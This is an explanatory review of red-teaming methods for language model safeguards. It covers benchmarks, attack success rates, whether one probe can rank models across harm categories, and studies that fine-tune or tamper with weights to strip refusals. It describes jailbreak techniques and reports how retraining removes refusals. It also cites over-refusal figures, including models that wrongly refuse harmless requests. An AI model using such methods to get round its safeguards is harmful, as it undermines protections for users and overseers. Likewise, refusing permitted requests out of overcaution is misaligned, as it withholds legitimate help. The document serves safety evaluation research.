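# Universal red-teaming: can one probe test a model's safeguards across all harm categories?

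## How red-teaming tests a model's safeguards

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Security teams have long used it on computer networks, and AI developers now use it on large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). For these models, failure usually means harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon or a convincing fraudulent email. The tester sends requests that the model should refuse, either plainly or in disguise, and counts how often it complies.

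A safeguard, which some papers call a "guardrail", is anything that stops a model from helping with harm. A hosted chatbot usually has two kinds. Training makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests, and the company that runs the chatbot may add filters that check users' messages and the model's replies.

### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Nothing in that process teaches the model to treat a request for a bomb recipe differently from a request for a cake recipe. The model learns to refuse in later training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an international review of AI safety research, describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind of output they rated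 well.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. Paid workers talked to a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to give lower scores to more harmful responses, then trained the chat model to produce responses that score well. They didn't define "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective, so the workers' choices stood in for a definition.

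Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that get past the model's refusals, then train the model to refuse those too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nearly all state-of-the-art models go through it. But developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

A model's safeguards don't necessarily remove what it knows. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) gives an example from drug chemistry. A model that can explain how manufacturers make aspirin may also be able to explain how to make an illegal drug, and deleting the second ability could damage the first. Some developers do filter dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues think may work better for complex harms such as weapons development than for simple ones such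 as offensive text. But in general, a model may still be able to do what it refuses to do, which leaves an attacker something to extract.

### Filters around the model

A filter is typically a separate classifier, often much smaller than the model it protects. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains that a filter placed before the model receives only the prompt and can reject it before the model runs. A filter placed after the model receives both the prompt and the response, so the same classifier can miss a harmful prompt on the way in and catch it once there is a response to read.

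Large AI companies arrange their safeguards differently. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, surveys their published descriptions. Anthropic has used one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. To catch biological misuse, OpenAI added two stages to the reasoning versions of GPT-5. A fast classifier detects the topic, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a filter at Google DeepMind that needs less computation, a small classifier that reads Gemini's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They call these classifiers "probes". The word has an unrelated, wider meaning in red-teaming, where it refers to any fixed procedure for testing safeguards, such as a set of prompts or one particular attack.

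Someone must choose the threshold for each filter. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its classifiers: a request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also flag some harmless requests. The margin is wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. When a biology request to Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic routes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so a flagged request doesn't always end in a refusal. A tester who sends such a request may therefore be scoring a different model's answer.

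A red-team result applies only to the system tested, and a model without filters is a different system from a hosted service that includes them, even when the two share a name. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) separately reports how often harmful requests succeed against the model without a filter, how often the filter detects them at the input, how often it detects them at the output, and how often they pass both checks. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the version without filters matters most, because users who run the model themselves can leave the filters out.

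### One test, step by step

The benchmarking organisation MLCommons released its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark is a good worked example because *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) documents each stage.

The tester first chooses a harm category, a class of harmful outcome. MLCommons uses eleven, which it calls hazards, among them violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The tester then chooses a seed request, the plain harmful request before anyone disguises it. MLCommons took 24 for each category from a public pool of about 12,000 prompts. The team ran the pool past twelve systems and kept a prompt only if at least two of the responses were unsafe, as evidence that it could draw out something harmful. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers picked 24 from the top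 75, preferring short, direct requests that would still work after being reworked. Most systems handle the selected requests safely when asked plainly, so the requests suit a test of whether an attack can change that.

The tester then sends the seed request unchanged, to get a baseline, and again with an attack. An attack, or jailbreak, is a change to the request or its context meant to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. It might wrap the request in a role-play, put it into a code, or add text that tells the model to disregard its instructions. Everything else stays fixed. In the MLCommons test, for example, each prompt started a new conversation, and the plain and attacked versions used the same generation settings.

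A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each response counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used specialised classifiers, 35 prompted a language model to act as judge, 14 searched the response for phrases of refusal, and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. MLCommons uses a group of language models that rate each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. The first measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second measures whether it gives real help in carrying it out. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response harmful; for privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies. If the attack has scrambled the request, the judge works from the original seed request, and it tries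 to decode the response if that is scrambled too.

The last step is an average. The usual measure, which 66 of the 76 papers in the review report, is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ attempts

For the violent crimes category in the MLCommons results, testers sent 24 seed requests to each of eight systems without an attack, making 192 attempts. Maple and colleagues report that 1.56% of the responses were harmful, or three responses (3 ÷ 192 = 0.0156). When the testers applied their attacks to the same seed requests, the share rose to 16.67%, or one response in six. The attacks therefore added about 15 percentage points. The attack success rate must be reported with the baseline because a model that already answers a tenth of plain requests harmfully would show a rate of about 10% under an attack that did nothing. Both figures also depend on the judge, because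 judges disagree about some responses.

### Harm categories and attacks are separate axes

A harm category is a type of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack is a method of getting the model to produce it, such as role-play. The two are easy to confuse because "the model failed on role-play" sounds much like "the model failed on violent crime". Maple and colleagues treat them as independent dimensions. A tester can try one attack on every category, or many attacks on one category.

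Red-teaming results can be arranged in a table with a row for each harm category, a column for each attack, and an attack success rate in each cell. MLCommons could score eleven of its twelve attacks, so its table would have 121 cells. Averaging each row gives a success rate for that category, and averaging each column gives one for that attack. In the published results, which pool the eight systems, the category averages run from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. The averages vary much more between kinds of attack: role-play and template attacks averaged 35.7%, while attacks that used encodings, direct overrides or small perturbations of the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%.

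MLCommons published averages for each attack and each harm category, but not the success rate of each attack within each category. The 16.67% average for violent crimes could arise if all eleven attacks worked a sixth of the time, or if two worked about 92% of the time and the other nine never did. In the second case, the result of a single test meant to replace the whole table would depend almost entirely on which attack the tester picked.

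Jailbreak testing does not make sense for every harm category. MLCommons left out a twelfth category, specialised advice on subjects such as law and medicine, because its standard for that category requires only that the system add a disclaimer, which someone determined enough to use a jailbreak would ignore.

Wording is another source of variation within every cell. A user could phrase a seed request in hundreds of ways without trying to disguise it, and the 24 requests for violent crimes stand in for all the others. A "universal jailbreak" is one attack that works on most requests in a stated set, so a researcher's claim to have found one applies only to that set. The set may cover many harm categories or just one, and it may include several phrasings of each request or just one.

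### From crowdworkers to "one prompt for all?"

Early red-teaming of language models relied heavily on people. The best-known collection, published by Ganguli and colleagues in 2022, contains 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, talked with the model, usually for one to four turns, and then rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The worker did not know which of several models was replying. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack.

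The collection contains nearly 39,000 attacks, but it is uneven. About 80% of them came from roughly 50 workers, and some workers reused a template with a few words swapped. Ganguli and colleagues later had reviewers label a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topic tags. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags, but so was "Other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed list of harms was unlikely to be comprehensive. They also noticed that the attacks had missed a whole kind of harm: no one had asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

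Human testing is also slow and expensive, so researchers began to automate it. Ganguli and colleagues already noted work in which a language model did the red-teaming. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the loop that later systems share, in which one model writes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the first model uses the score to revise the attack. Other methods use access to a model's parameters to compute which added characters are most likely to overcome a refusal. Purpura and colleagues still see a role for human testers, who did better than the automated methods in one comparison of multi-turn attacks.

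Researchers developed standard benchmarks alongside the automated attacks to make results comparable. AdvBench, from 2023, supplied 520 harmful requests, and the papers in Wan and colleagues' review reused it more than any other dataset. HarmBench and JailbreakBench followed, each with a fixed set of requests and a fixed way of judging the responses. Developers also run their own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested single harmful requests, longer conversations, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model should not refuse. The model did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on the single requests but about as well as its predecessor in the longer conversations.

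In 2023, Bhardwaj and Poria considered whether a single prompt could test every model. They tried three prompt attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful questions. One attack succeeded on 74% of the questions with the first Claude model they tested and on 2.4% with ChatGPT. Another succeeded on 17% with that Claude model and 72.8% with ChatGPT. They concluded that prompt attacks are too specific to particular models to serve as a general test. They thought a good probe should be able to evaluate any system and leave it unchanged. They instead proposed retraining the model to break its refusals, and wrote that this approach "paves the way toward universal red-teaming".

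They used "universal" to mean that the method works on any model. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would want a universal method to do more. The question is whether one fixed procedure, run on any model, can show how well its safeguards hold against every category of harm, however a user phrases the request.

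## The properties a universal probe would need

In 2023 Bhardwaj and Poria set two requirements for a good probe. Invariance means that "the evaluator should not modify the characteristics of a system", so a probe fails if it changes the model's intrinsic behaviour or its knowledge. Universality means that the probe "should be able to evaluate any given system".

They judged that prompt attacks tend to satisfy invariance, because a prompt leaves the model as it was, but fail universality, because each attack worked on some models and not others. This is a stricter test than their definition, which asks that a probe can "evaluate any given system". An attack that rarely succeeds on ChatGPT has still evaluated it in some sense, and the low success rate could mean that ChatGPT has good safeguards. But another of their attacks succeeded on most of the same questions, so the low rate depended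 heavily on the choice of attack. To evaluate a system, a probe has to return a number that reflects the system rather than the choice of attack.

A probe could run on every model and leave each one unchanged even if it consisted of a single question about picking locks. To answer the wider question, it would also have to cover every harm category and every phrasing.

*HarmBench* (2024) starts from a different list: breadth, comparability and robust metrics. Breadth includes coverage of harm categories, since an attack that works on only a few harmful behaviours may be of little practical use. Comparability requires everyone to test under the same settings. The HarmBench team found that the maximum response length, which earlier studies had not standardised, could drastically change the attack success rate. Robust metrics remain reliable when attackers and defenders both try to improve their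 scores, which is a reason to hold back some requests and judges.

### Six properties and how to test for them

The 2023 requirement is that a probe work across models. Researchers can test this by running the probe on a varied panel of systems and checking that it gives a usable result on each. A probe that returns almost zero for half the panel has failed if those models differ under other attacks. The access a probe needs also limits where it can run. Maple and colleagues use only a system's prompt interface and assume nothing about how the system is built, so their benchmark can run on a bare model or on a service with filters. A probe that changes the model's parameters can't run on a hosted service unless the owner permits it.

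A universal probe needs to cover all harm categories, meaning that its result holds for every category, including those it never sampled. The natural test is to leave out each category in turn, rank a set of models with the probe, and check whether the ranking holds when the same models are tested directly on the omitted category. Many evaluations cover only some categories. Maple and colleagues give the example of a security leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI, which covers offensive hacking and weapons such as chemical and biological ones but leaves out hate, self-harm and non-violent crime. Its scores would be evidence about hate only if the leave-one-out test succeeded. Even a probe that passes this test for every listed category could miss an unlisted harm.

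The other 2023 requirement is invariance, meaning that the probe leaves the model unchanged. A tester can check this by measuring the model's general abilities before and after the probe, as Bhardwaj and Poria did with three standard benchmarks covering truthfulness, general knowledge and common sense. A prompt easily meets this requirement if every request starts a new conversation. Even if the model is unchanged, its response may not be natural. Bhardwaj and Poria also worried that an attack prompt might lead a model to act harmfully in an artificial way, so that the tester measures the prompt as much as the model.

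Invariance to wording means that the result stays the same when someone rephrases the request without changing its meaning. Testers can check this by writing several versions of each seed request, having people confirm that the versions have the same meaning, and comparing the results. Under a strict standard, every version should produce the same attack success rate. For choosing between models, it is enough that every version ranks them in the same order.

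Discrimination is how much a probe's results differ between well-guarded and badly guarded models. Testing for it requires models whose ranking is known independently of the probe, such as one service with its filters on and then off. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that discrimination, not attack success, determines how much a red-team result is worth as evidence. A request that every model refuses, or that every model answers, has no discrimination.

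The sixth property is a check on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound sensitive, and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical orderings). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless requests. Wrongful refusals averaged 16.3% for hate and discrimination but 3.3% for illegal activities, so the harmless requests need to cover the categories too.

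The probe's harmless requests also need to come in the same disguise as the harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, explains why. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmless requests written in a code. If it refuses 10% of the same requests in plain text, it is reacting to the code, not the content. If it already refuses 95% in plain text, the code has made little difference. This may matter for the MLCommons results, in which three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some systems may refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, although genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, or judging errors could also explain the result.

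### When one attack would be enough

Whether a single attack can stand in for many depends on how the model, the harm category, the attack and the wording combine. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. Statisticians use log-odds because the same change in odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. For example, doubling the odds raises a 10% success rate to about 18% and a 50% rate to about 67%, but it increases the log-odds by the same amount in both cases.

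The simplest possibility is that the four effects add:

log-odds of success = baseline + model + category + attack + wording

Each term is a number. A weakly guarded model has a high model term, an effective attack has a high attack term, and neither number depends on the others. Now compare models A and B on the same category, with the same attack and wording. Everything cancels except the model terms:

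log-odds for A − log-odds for B = model term for A − model term for B

The difference between A and B is the same in every cell of the table, so if A is safer under one attack, it is safer under all attacks, in every category and wording. The same subtraction works for categories, so trying one attack in one wording on each category ranks the categories correctly for every model. More attacks would make the estimates more precise but would never change the true order.

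If the effects add, a new model would also need much less testing. In a table the size of the MLCommons one, each model has 121 success rates. Once earlier tests have established the category and attack terms, only the model's own term is unknown, and it can be estimated from any one cell. For example, if the odds of success are always three times as high in one category as in another, a model that fails 10% of the time in the harder category has odds of 1 to 9 there and 3 to 9 in the easier one. Its failure rate in the easier category is therefore 25%, which can be calculated without testing that category.

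A single probe can still work when requests differ greatly in difficulty, provided the easy requests are easy for every model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, found that which harmful behaviour was requested accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, measured on the log-odds scale. With that spread, if an average request succeeded half the time, one that was a standard deviation easier would succeed about 94% of the time.

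The argument fails when the effects interact, meaning that the size of one depends on another. Take two models and two harm categories, with invented failure rates:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With equal numbers of requests from each category, models A and B have identical pooled scores, so a buyer who saw only those scores would think the models equally safe. But a probe that uses category 1 ranks A as safer, while one that uses category 2 ranks B as safer. Each probe is accurate for the category it tests, so running them more times would not resolve the disagreement.

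If the effects added, these numbers would be impossible. Going from category 1 to category 2 multiplies A's odds of failing by nine, so it would have to multiply B's by nine too. B would then fail about 79% of the time on category 2, making it worse than A on both categories.

Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled score depends on the mix of requests. Whoever sets the mix therefore decides the ranking, perhaps without realising it. If three quarters of the requests came from category 1, A would score 20% and look safer than B, but if three quarters came from category 2, A would score 40% and look less safe.

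### Signs that the effects interact

The MLCommons averages look hard to fit to an additive pattern. For violent crimes, the attacks raised the unsafe rate from 1.56% to 16.67%, which multiplies the odds by about 13. The category with the highest rate on plain requests started at 20.31%, and no category went above 22.66% under attack, so its odds rose by 15% at most. These are averages over eight systems, and the 1.56% rests on three responses, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The three systems that did better under attack are more direct evidence against an additive pattern, because under that pattern a given set of attacks would push every model in the same direction.

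*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a real case similar to the invented example. Franco ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models faced two of the attacks: a one-shot persuasive rewording, and a tree search in which an attacker model tries many versions of a request and develops the promising ones. On cybersecurity, these two attacks succeeded in 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against the newer Fable 5.1. On ethical and social harms, such as hate speech and harassment, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable, at 12.6% compared with about 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which makes the size of the gaps uncertain. But a stronger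 attacker would probably raise the rates in both categories, so it doesn't easily explain the reversal.

The third model, Fable 5, however, had the lowest rate in nine of the ten categories and missed first place in the tenth, child safety, by 0.13 percentage points. Testing almost any single category would have identified it as the most robust of the three. Interactions between model and category mislead a tester only when they are larger than the overall gap between the models, and a tester with one probe can't tell whether they are.

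Changing the language of an attack can also reverse which model is more vulnerable. For *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate 363 English attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish and tested both versions on four models. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses. Text-only attacks in English succeeded 55.4% of the time against Pixtral Large and 30.5% against Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the rates were 33.3% and 36.4%, making Qwen Omni the more vulnerable. A more lenient Spanish panel could have lowered both rates, but it would not naturally lower one and raise the other. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single correction factor applied to the English scores could recover the Spanish ranking.

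A larger statistical test comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who applied methods from educational testing to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Their analysis treats a model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. They compared an additive version, in which every question separates strong students from weak ones equally sharply, with one in which the sharpness varies:

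log-odds of a safe response = sharpness × (model's ability − question's difficulty)

The data rejected the additive version on all eight benchmarks. A single probe can still rank models as long as the sharpness is positive, because a model with more ability then does better on every question, although the order of the questions by difficulty may differ between models. A well-chosen short test can also work well. About ten questions, picked one at a time to suit the model, estimated several full benchmark scores with less error than ten random questions.

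The more serious difficulty is that one ability did not describe the models adequately. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in their abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. This is partly because the benchmarks included tests of truthfulness and of wrongful refusals. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusal of harmful requests, were closely correlated (0.89). A single score is therefore better supported for refusal than for safety as a whole.

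Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a similar pattern outside jailbreaking, using benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and wrongful refusal. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. He estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with only five models in the calculation, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show that a combined score fails or to justify relying on one.

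A probe's results also depend on the judge that scores the responses. Wan and colleagues gave identical responses to eight evaluators and found that, in one comparison, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed which of two models looked more robust. In Franco's results, Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two of the five judges are enough to count a success, and better if three or more are required. Clear differences between models tend to persist, though. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under twelve versions of the judge's instructions. The rankings mostly agreed (an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order), and the reversals were among the models in the middle. A probe could therefore identify a very unsafe model under almost any judge and still be useless for choosing between two similar ones.

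### Properties that pull against each other

A probe strong enough to break every model would satisfy several of the six properties, because it would work on any system, in any category and in any wording. But it would succeed nearly 100% of the time, so it could not tell a well-guarded model from a badly guarded one. Strength and discrimination conflict even at much lower success rates. Franco's tree search, the stronger of his two shared attacks, succeeded on 10.1% of the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered at all, compared with 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The rates for the weaker persuasion attack were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, a far wider spread.

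Excluding unanswered prompts is debatable, because not answering can be a safeguard. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. If unanswered prompts count as failed attacks, the tree search separates the two models more clearly, with success rates of 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8. But counting them this way makes the check on harmless requests essential, because a tester needs to know whether Fable 5 was detecting harm or just answering less often.

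Measuring how much work a strong probe needs might help a tester distinguish some models. The timing of successes would hardly have distinguished Fable 5 from Fable 5.1, though, because the tree search found about half of its successes at the first step against both.

Adaptive attacks also make results harder to compare across models. A search that revises its prompts after each refusal uses the same procedure on every model but sends each one different text. This helps it find weaknesses that differ between models, but it also makes the result depend on how good the attacker is. A fixed prompt gives every model the same test but misses any weakness that a slightly different prompt would find. It also becomes less useful if it is made public, because developers can train against it. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason, among others, which makes its results harder for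 outsiders to reproduce.

Adding categories, attacks and paraphrases makes a test more representative, but it leaves a tester with a fixed budget fewer attempts for each combination, which makes the results less precise. MLCommons applied a range of attacks to the same small set of seed requests, so all the attacked prompts in a category derive from at most 24 requests. Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results by category, partly because they could not yet give reliable margins of error.

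Leaving the model unchanged conflicts with testing every harm category. Prompts don't alter the model, but they run into its refusals, which differ from model to model. Changing the parameters can remove the refusals directly, but the tester then has to show that the altered model's behavior is still evidence about the original.

Researchers have responded to these conflicts in three ways. Bhardwaj and Poria propose retraining each model to break its refusals, so that the result no longer depends on finding the right prompt. Others search for one attack that works on nearly all models and requests, and use that as the test. A third approach replaces the single probe with a grid of harm categories and attacks, which takes more testing but shows where a model is weak.

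## The view that retraining the model gives a universal probe

Bhardwaj and Poria rejected attack prompts as a universal test because each one worked on some models and failed on others. Their alternative, which they call "unalignment", is to train the finished model a little further (fine-tune it) on examples in which harmful requests get helpful answers. The tester then asks the model new harmful questions in plain wording and counts how many it answers.

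Their case depends on a distinction between shallow and deep safeguards. A model has shallow safeguards if it has learned the surface pattern of refusing without any deeper change in its behaviour. Their example is Vicuna, an open model trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies, which refused most harmful questions when asked directly but complied under simple prompt attacks. If a model's safeguards are deep, an attacker would struggle to find any systematic way to bypass them. A failed prompt attack can't show that safeguards are deep, because another prompt might succeed, and finding it may take an expert a long time. Retraining acts on the refusals themselves, so in their view it measures how deep the safeguards are in any model a tester can fine-tune.

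They suggested that developers could use the method to compare alignment techniques and to find harmful material or bias left in a model by its training data. They preferred a model that stays safe even after someone tries to unalign it.

### The 2023 experiment

Bhardwaj and Poria retrained seven models: four versions of Vicuna, two of Meta's Llama-2-chat, and ChatGPT, which they retrained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They asked each model 700 harmful questions before and after retraining, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They also asked 101 questions that invite biased answers about politics, race, gender and religion, such as which of two politicians would lead better. In the table, 7B and 13B stand for seven and thirteen billion parameters.

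| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Biased answers before (of 101) | Biased answers after (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1-7B | 7.0% | 90.7% | 47 | 61 |
| Vicuna-1-13B | 4.4% | 92.8% | 65 | 66 |
| Vicuna-2-7B | 9.0% | 92.2% | 72 | 63 |
| Vicuna-2-13B | 6.0% | 86.1% | 45 | 34 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.4% | 93.5% | 11 | 75 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.3% | 93.1% | 10 | 65 |
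| ChatGPT | 2.7% | 87.8% | 12 | 57 |

The average attack success rate across the six open models rose from 4.5% to 91.4%. This was a strong result by their own definition of universality, because no prompt attack in their earlier comparison had come close to working on every model.

They tested their other requirement, invariance, by running three standard benchmarks on the open models. The average score fell from 48.07 to 47.68 for truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and from 79.47 to 77.38 for common sense (HellaSwag). They report a slight rise in general knowledge (MMLU), from 50.55 to 50.71, but the six scores in their table average 50.08, a slight fall. These changes are small, although Llama-2-chat-13B lost nearly five points on HellaSwag. They published no such scores for ChatGPT. The seven models were also not all trained the same way, because three of the Vicuna models needed adjustments to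 protect their general abilities and ChatGPT received a different amount of training from the rest.

### Retrained models end up looking alike

The retrained models all scored between about 86% and 94%. With 700 questions, sampling error alone could move each score by about two points in either direction, so most of the differences between the models mean little.

Retraining also puts the models in the wrong order, if the score is supposed to reflect how well guarded a model was. Bhardwaj and Poria say that Llama-2-chat had gone through safety alignment and Vicuna had not. The two Llama-2-chat models gave the fewest harmful answers to plain questions before retraining, but the most after it. A prompt attack that Bhardwaj and Poria counted as a failure reflected the difference in safety alignment better. It asked the model to reason step by step, and it succeeded on 46% to 71% of a set of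 200 questions with the Vicuna models but on 5% or fewer with Llama-2-chat and ChatGPT. Comparing models requires differences like these, as long as they come from the safeguards.

The experiment included no model with deep safeguards, so it couldn't show that the probe would give such a model a better score. All seven models may have had shallow safeguards, as a defender of the method could argue, and a probe of depth should then give them all the same bad score.

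The bias results vary much more. Biased answers rose from 11 to 75 on Llama-2-chat-7B but fell from 45 to 34 on Vicuna-2-13B. Bhardwaj and Poria say this is because nobody had trained Vicuna to avoid bias, so retraining had no safeguard to break. That explains why the number didn't rise, but not why it fell by a quarter. The effect also varied within a single model. After retraining, ChatGPT gave biased answers to all 20 political questions, up from 2, but to only 8 of the 20 on gender, up from 6. Llama-2-chat-7B went from 0 to 20 on the same gender questions, so it looked better than ChatGPT before retraining and worse afterwards. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one retraining step doesn't weaken safeguards equally for every kind of harm.

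### Revealing harm or teaching it

Training a model on harmful answers and then finding that it gives harmful answers sounds circular. Bhardwaj and Poria reply that none of the test questions appeared in the training examples, and that fewer than 2% closely resembled one. They cite the benchmark scores as evidence that the model's knowledge stayed much the same. They also checked whether retraining had made the models produce harmful-sounding nonsense. The harmful answers averaged 9.62 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 8.90 for harmful answers the same models gave to a role-play attack.

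The separate questions rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have learned a general habit of complying. The more plausible defence is that the model learned this habit in retraining but must already have had the information, because it answers questions on many subjects the retraining didn't cover. The benchmark scores add only a little support, since a test of general knowledge would hardly register a small amount of new harmful knowledge. A high helpfulness score also doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

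This defence works less well for bias. The model has no stored fact about which politician would lead better, so if it starts naming one after retraining, it may be revealing a preference that the safeguards had concealed, or it may have learned to pick a side whenever someone asks it to.

Bhardwaj and Poria acknowledged that beyond a certain amount of training, more examples did not raise ChatGPT's success rate. They suspected that by then the training was changing the model more than it was uncovering hidden harm.

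Later experiments with harmless training data give better evidence that retraining uncovers an existing ability to give harmful answers, because harmless examples can't teach a model that ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three models on ordinary questions and answers made all of them more harmful. The researchers then repeated the training on versions with selected weights (parameters) removed. Removing the weights lowered the harm score after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.300 to 0.036 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.224 to 0.153 for the largest model, which was from the Qwen family. Fine-tuning therefore seems to work at least partly by releasing harmful behavior that those weights already help to produce.

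But the effect of retraining also depends on the training material. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small Llama model on harmless questions with human-written answers, and another on the same questions with answers the model itself had written. Training on the model's own answers weakened its safeguards far less. They concluded that most of the weakening comes from the newness of the content rather than the mechanics of further training. A tester who retrains a model therefore measures its response to particular material, much as a tester who prompts it measures its response to particular words.

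### From a universal probe to an upper bound

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) have since made a more modest case for changing a model's weights. A search for harmful prompts finds only the worst behaviour discovered so far, and the true worst case may be much worse. Borrowing from engineers, who design buildings to withstand loads well beyond those they expect, the researchers propose stress-testing models by "tampering", which means altering the weights or internal activations. They think the results are informative even about models that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

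Their main experiment concerned unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They took 65 versions of one Llama model trained to unlearn hazardous biology and attacked each with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The best unlearned version scored 0.26, about what guessing would produce, and the strongest prompt attack raised its score only to 0.28. A tester using only prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the strongest tampering attack brought the score back to 0.66.

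Che and colleagues found that the better result from two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

Cautious estimates don't necessarily rank models well. Milder changes, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the institute's private attack more closely than adversarial fine-tuning did. When Che and colleagues tried to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks, adding tampering results to other prompt results raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The best predictions usually combined several families of attack, so fine-tuning worked best as one test among several. All the models came from a single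 original, and the refusal part of the study covered only nine of them, too few to show a reliable correlation with prompt attacks.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals on a larger scale. It applied nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging version of each attack on each model. It accepted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its ability, as when one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes an attacker who would have little use for such a model, because they want it to answer harmful requests and keep its general ability.

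Every one of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under its worst attack. The models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defences all finished between 0.86 and 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, started at 0.64 and its base version at 0.31, so the attacks almost eliminated a large difference between the two. These results repeat the pattern in Bhardwaj and Poria's, with newer models and a much more careful method.

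Some of the remaining differences may not come from safeguards, because a harm score that rewards detailed and convincing answers partly measures competence. After tampering, the instruction-trained Llama models tended to score as more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers, while refusal rates were similar. With Qwen, the base versions scored as more harmful.

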